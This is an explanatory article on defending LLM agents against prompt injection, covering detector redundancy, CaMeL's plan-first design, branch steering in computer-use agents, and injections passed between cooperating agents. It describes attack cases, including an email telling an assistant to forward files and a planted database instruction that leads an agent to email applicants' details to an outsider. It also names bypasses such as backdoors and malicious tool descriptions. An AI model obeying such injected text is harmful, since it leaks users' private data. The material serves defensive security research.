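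Redundancy can reduce false alarms. If the agent stops only when two detectors both raise an alarm, and their false alarms are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01% and about half the alarms are right. If the second detector also flags half of the harmless documents that the first one flags, the rate falls only to 0.5%, and about 1 alarm in 50 is right. In either case, an attacker has to evade only one of the two detectors. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work on different principles, because an attacker would then have to evade all of them at once. That requires stopping the agent when any one of them raises an alarm, so most of their false alarms add up.

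Some alarms correctly flag an injection but are unnecessary because the model would have ignored it. *BASIS* (2026) counts these separately from false alarms on clean text. MELON avoids many of them by raising an alarm only when the normal run is about to follow the injected instruction.

The 99% detection rate is also a failing grade in application security, according to Willison (2025) in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, because an attacker's job is to find the 1% of attacks that get through. He prefers a defence that does not depend on recognising attacks.

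### A plan made from the user's request alone

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed such a defence in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Their system, CaMeL, builds on a design that Willison published in 2023. It has two models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out a plan step by step:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees what the tools return.
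- The quarantined model reads emails, web pages and files. It can return values, such as a date or a name, but it cannot call tools.
- The interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. It attaches a tag to every value that records where the value came from and who may read it.

In Willison's example, a user asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. The privileged model writes a plan to fetch the latest email, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it, and send the reminder to that address.

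The interpreter fetches the email and tags it as untrusted. The quarantined model reads it and returns an address, which inherits the email's tag. The plan accepts only text in the form of an email address, so it would reject a paragraph of instructions. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the sending tool's policy. In this case, the policy allows the message if the user already trusts the recipient; otherwise the user must approve it.

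Now suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the user's files to an outsider. The instruction may corrupt the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tools, and the plan has no step that forwards files. At most, the model can return the outsider's address instead of Bob's. In Willison's 2023 design, the reminder would then have gone to the outsider. With CaMeL's tags and policies, the interpreter asks the user before sending it, because the address is untrusted and unfamiliar.

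The plan also exists before the agent acts, so a program can check it in advance. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for rules that cover a whole task, such as a rule that a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path through the plan breaks the rule, the checker returns that path and the privileged model repairs the plan before the agent calls any tool.

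### What the fixed plan costs

CaMeL has stopped nearly every attack in published tests, but the share of tasks it completes varies between reports. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its original performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's. Other researchers' later results were much less favourable. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the rival. On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, CaMeL cut attack success from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of any defence tested, and completed 27.5% of the tasks.

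The policies account for some of the loss. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching them on halved the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed.

The rest comes mostly from having to plan without seeing any tool output. The privileged model must write code to handle that output, so it needs an exact description of the format in advance. Sometimes an unexpected result shows that another step is needed, but by then the plan cannot change. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, the privileged model can't plan the tasks because it isn't allowed to read the list. MELON raised false alarms on the same kind of request. Both defences treat an outside document that determines the agent's actions as an attack, even when the user wants the document to do so, as in these tasks.

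*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared planning a whole task at the start with planning one step at a time. With GPT-4o-mini and no attack, whole-task plans scored 10 out of 100 on the paper's measure of planning effectiveness, and step-by-step plans scored 66. Two other models showed similar gaps.

Better models may lose less performance under CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave five models 112 industrial maintenance and data tasks. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran CaMeL without policies, so these figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan. On a separate set of 949 attack cases, GPT-5.5 had no failures even without CaMeL. They warn against reading this as immunity, since the attacks were fixed in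 advance.

### False values in a sound plan

CaMeL protects the list of possible actions, but untrusted text still supplies many of the values those actions use. If the email gives the wrong time for the meeting, the assistant will pass on the wrong time. If an invoice overstates the amount due, the quarantined model will read that amount correctly and the plan will pay it, unless a policy limits the amount. The tag on a value records that it came from the invoice but can't show whether it is true. A policy that allows any familiar recipient would also accept a false address if it belonged to another of the user's contacts.

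A designer can ask the user to approve every value from an untrusted source, but most of these requests will be false alarms because most of the values are harmless. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper's warning about "user fatigue", which he explains as users starting to approve everything when they face constant requests.

False values matter more when a plan has many branches. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. The privileged model has no access to the screen, so its plan has to cover everything that might appear, such as a cookie notice or a login page. These plans had about 40 branches on average, versus about four for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models that can access the screen as they work.

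No web page could add an action to these plans, but a page could make the quarantined model misreport what was on the screen and so send the agent down the wrong planned branch. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tested two redundant checks against it, one that compared a screenshot of the page with the code behind it and one that asked a second model to confirm what the first had seen. Neither fully prevented the attack, because an attacker who controls part of a page can influence both the screenshot and the code, and both models look at the same screenshot.

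A more promising fix adds further limits to the plan, which the attacker cannot change. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system that decides in advance which web requests and tool calls each branch may make. It blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attack cases (98%), but such limits stop only the actions their author thought to exclude.

The guarantee also depends on the interpreter tracking every value correctly. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependency when a value depends on a branch the program did not take. They designed a small programming language that tracks such dependencies and proved its protection in Lean, which checks proofs by computer. An agent written in their language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL running without policies, and two of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded.

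### Separate authority instead of a vote

CaMeL's two models have different jobs, and nothing compares their answers, so they don't work like redundant channels that vote. Garby and colleagues call this arrangement a separation of duty. The term also describes the rule in many companies that a clerk enters an invoice and a manager approves its payment, and neither may do the other's job.

The protection therefore does not depend on how the models' errors are correlated. Even if the two models are identical copies, the email cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads it. Unlike reading web passages separately, which limits how many answers a page can affect, CaMeL limits what any page can affect, however many pages the attacker writes.

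This is possible because the user's request is a source of information that the attacker cannot write to. If the user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the protection disappears, because the privileged model reads the text as part of its instructions. A backdoor planted in the privileged model during training would also get around the protection, and so would a malicious tool description, because the model has to read tool descriptions to plan.

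Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which Willison describes in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), is a simpler rule that applies the same idea without a special interpreter. In a single session, an agent should have at most two of these three: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the power to change things or send messages out. A task that needs all three requires human approval or some other reliable check. For example, an agent that reads strangers' emails and private files can draft a reply, but a person has to send it.

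### When agents pass messages to each other

Larger systems divide work among several agents, and one agent can pass untrusted text to another that treats it as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A user asked the coordinating agent to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent got the data from a database agent, whose database contained an injected instruction, and put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sent messages. Neither of the first two agents changed its plan, but the third treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its plan included an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

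Their remedy gives each agent two separate inputs. One carries instructions, and the interpreter keeps out anything that came from a tool. The other carries data, with its tags still attached, and the receiving agent's privileged model cannot read it. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent separately, and never when the agents also kept instructions and data apart. Every attack in that 0.2% had crossed from one agent to another, as the injected database text did. Separating the inputs lowered task completion on the maintenance tasks by only a further 3.2 points on average.

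Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, used signed messages instead. In their system of six agents that analyse financial documents, every message carries a cryptographic signature and a record of which agent wrote it, for which task, and who contributed to it earlier. A receiving agent sets aside any message without a valid signature. The success rate of injections passed between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. A hijacked agent can presumably still sign its own messages, so the improvement probably came mainly from stopping messages that imitated another sender and from the record of earlier contributors.

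Signatures made no difference to injections that arrived through tools, such as an instruction in a retrieved document. These still succeeded 43% of the time. A signature can prove that the retrieval agent sent the text and that nobody has altered it, but the harmful instruction was already there when the agent signed. To catch such injections, Paul and Nandy added checks at each agent's boundary, including a classifier that looks for instructions in data. The checks lowered their success rate to 9.5%, with false alarms on 2.3% of messages. If one message in 10,000 were malicious, only about 1 alarm in 230 would be for a real attack, even if the checks caught every attack.
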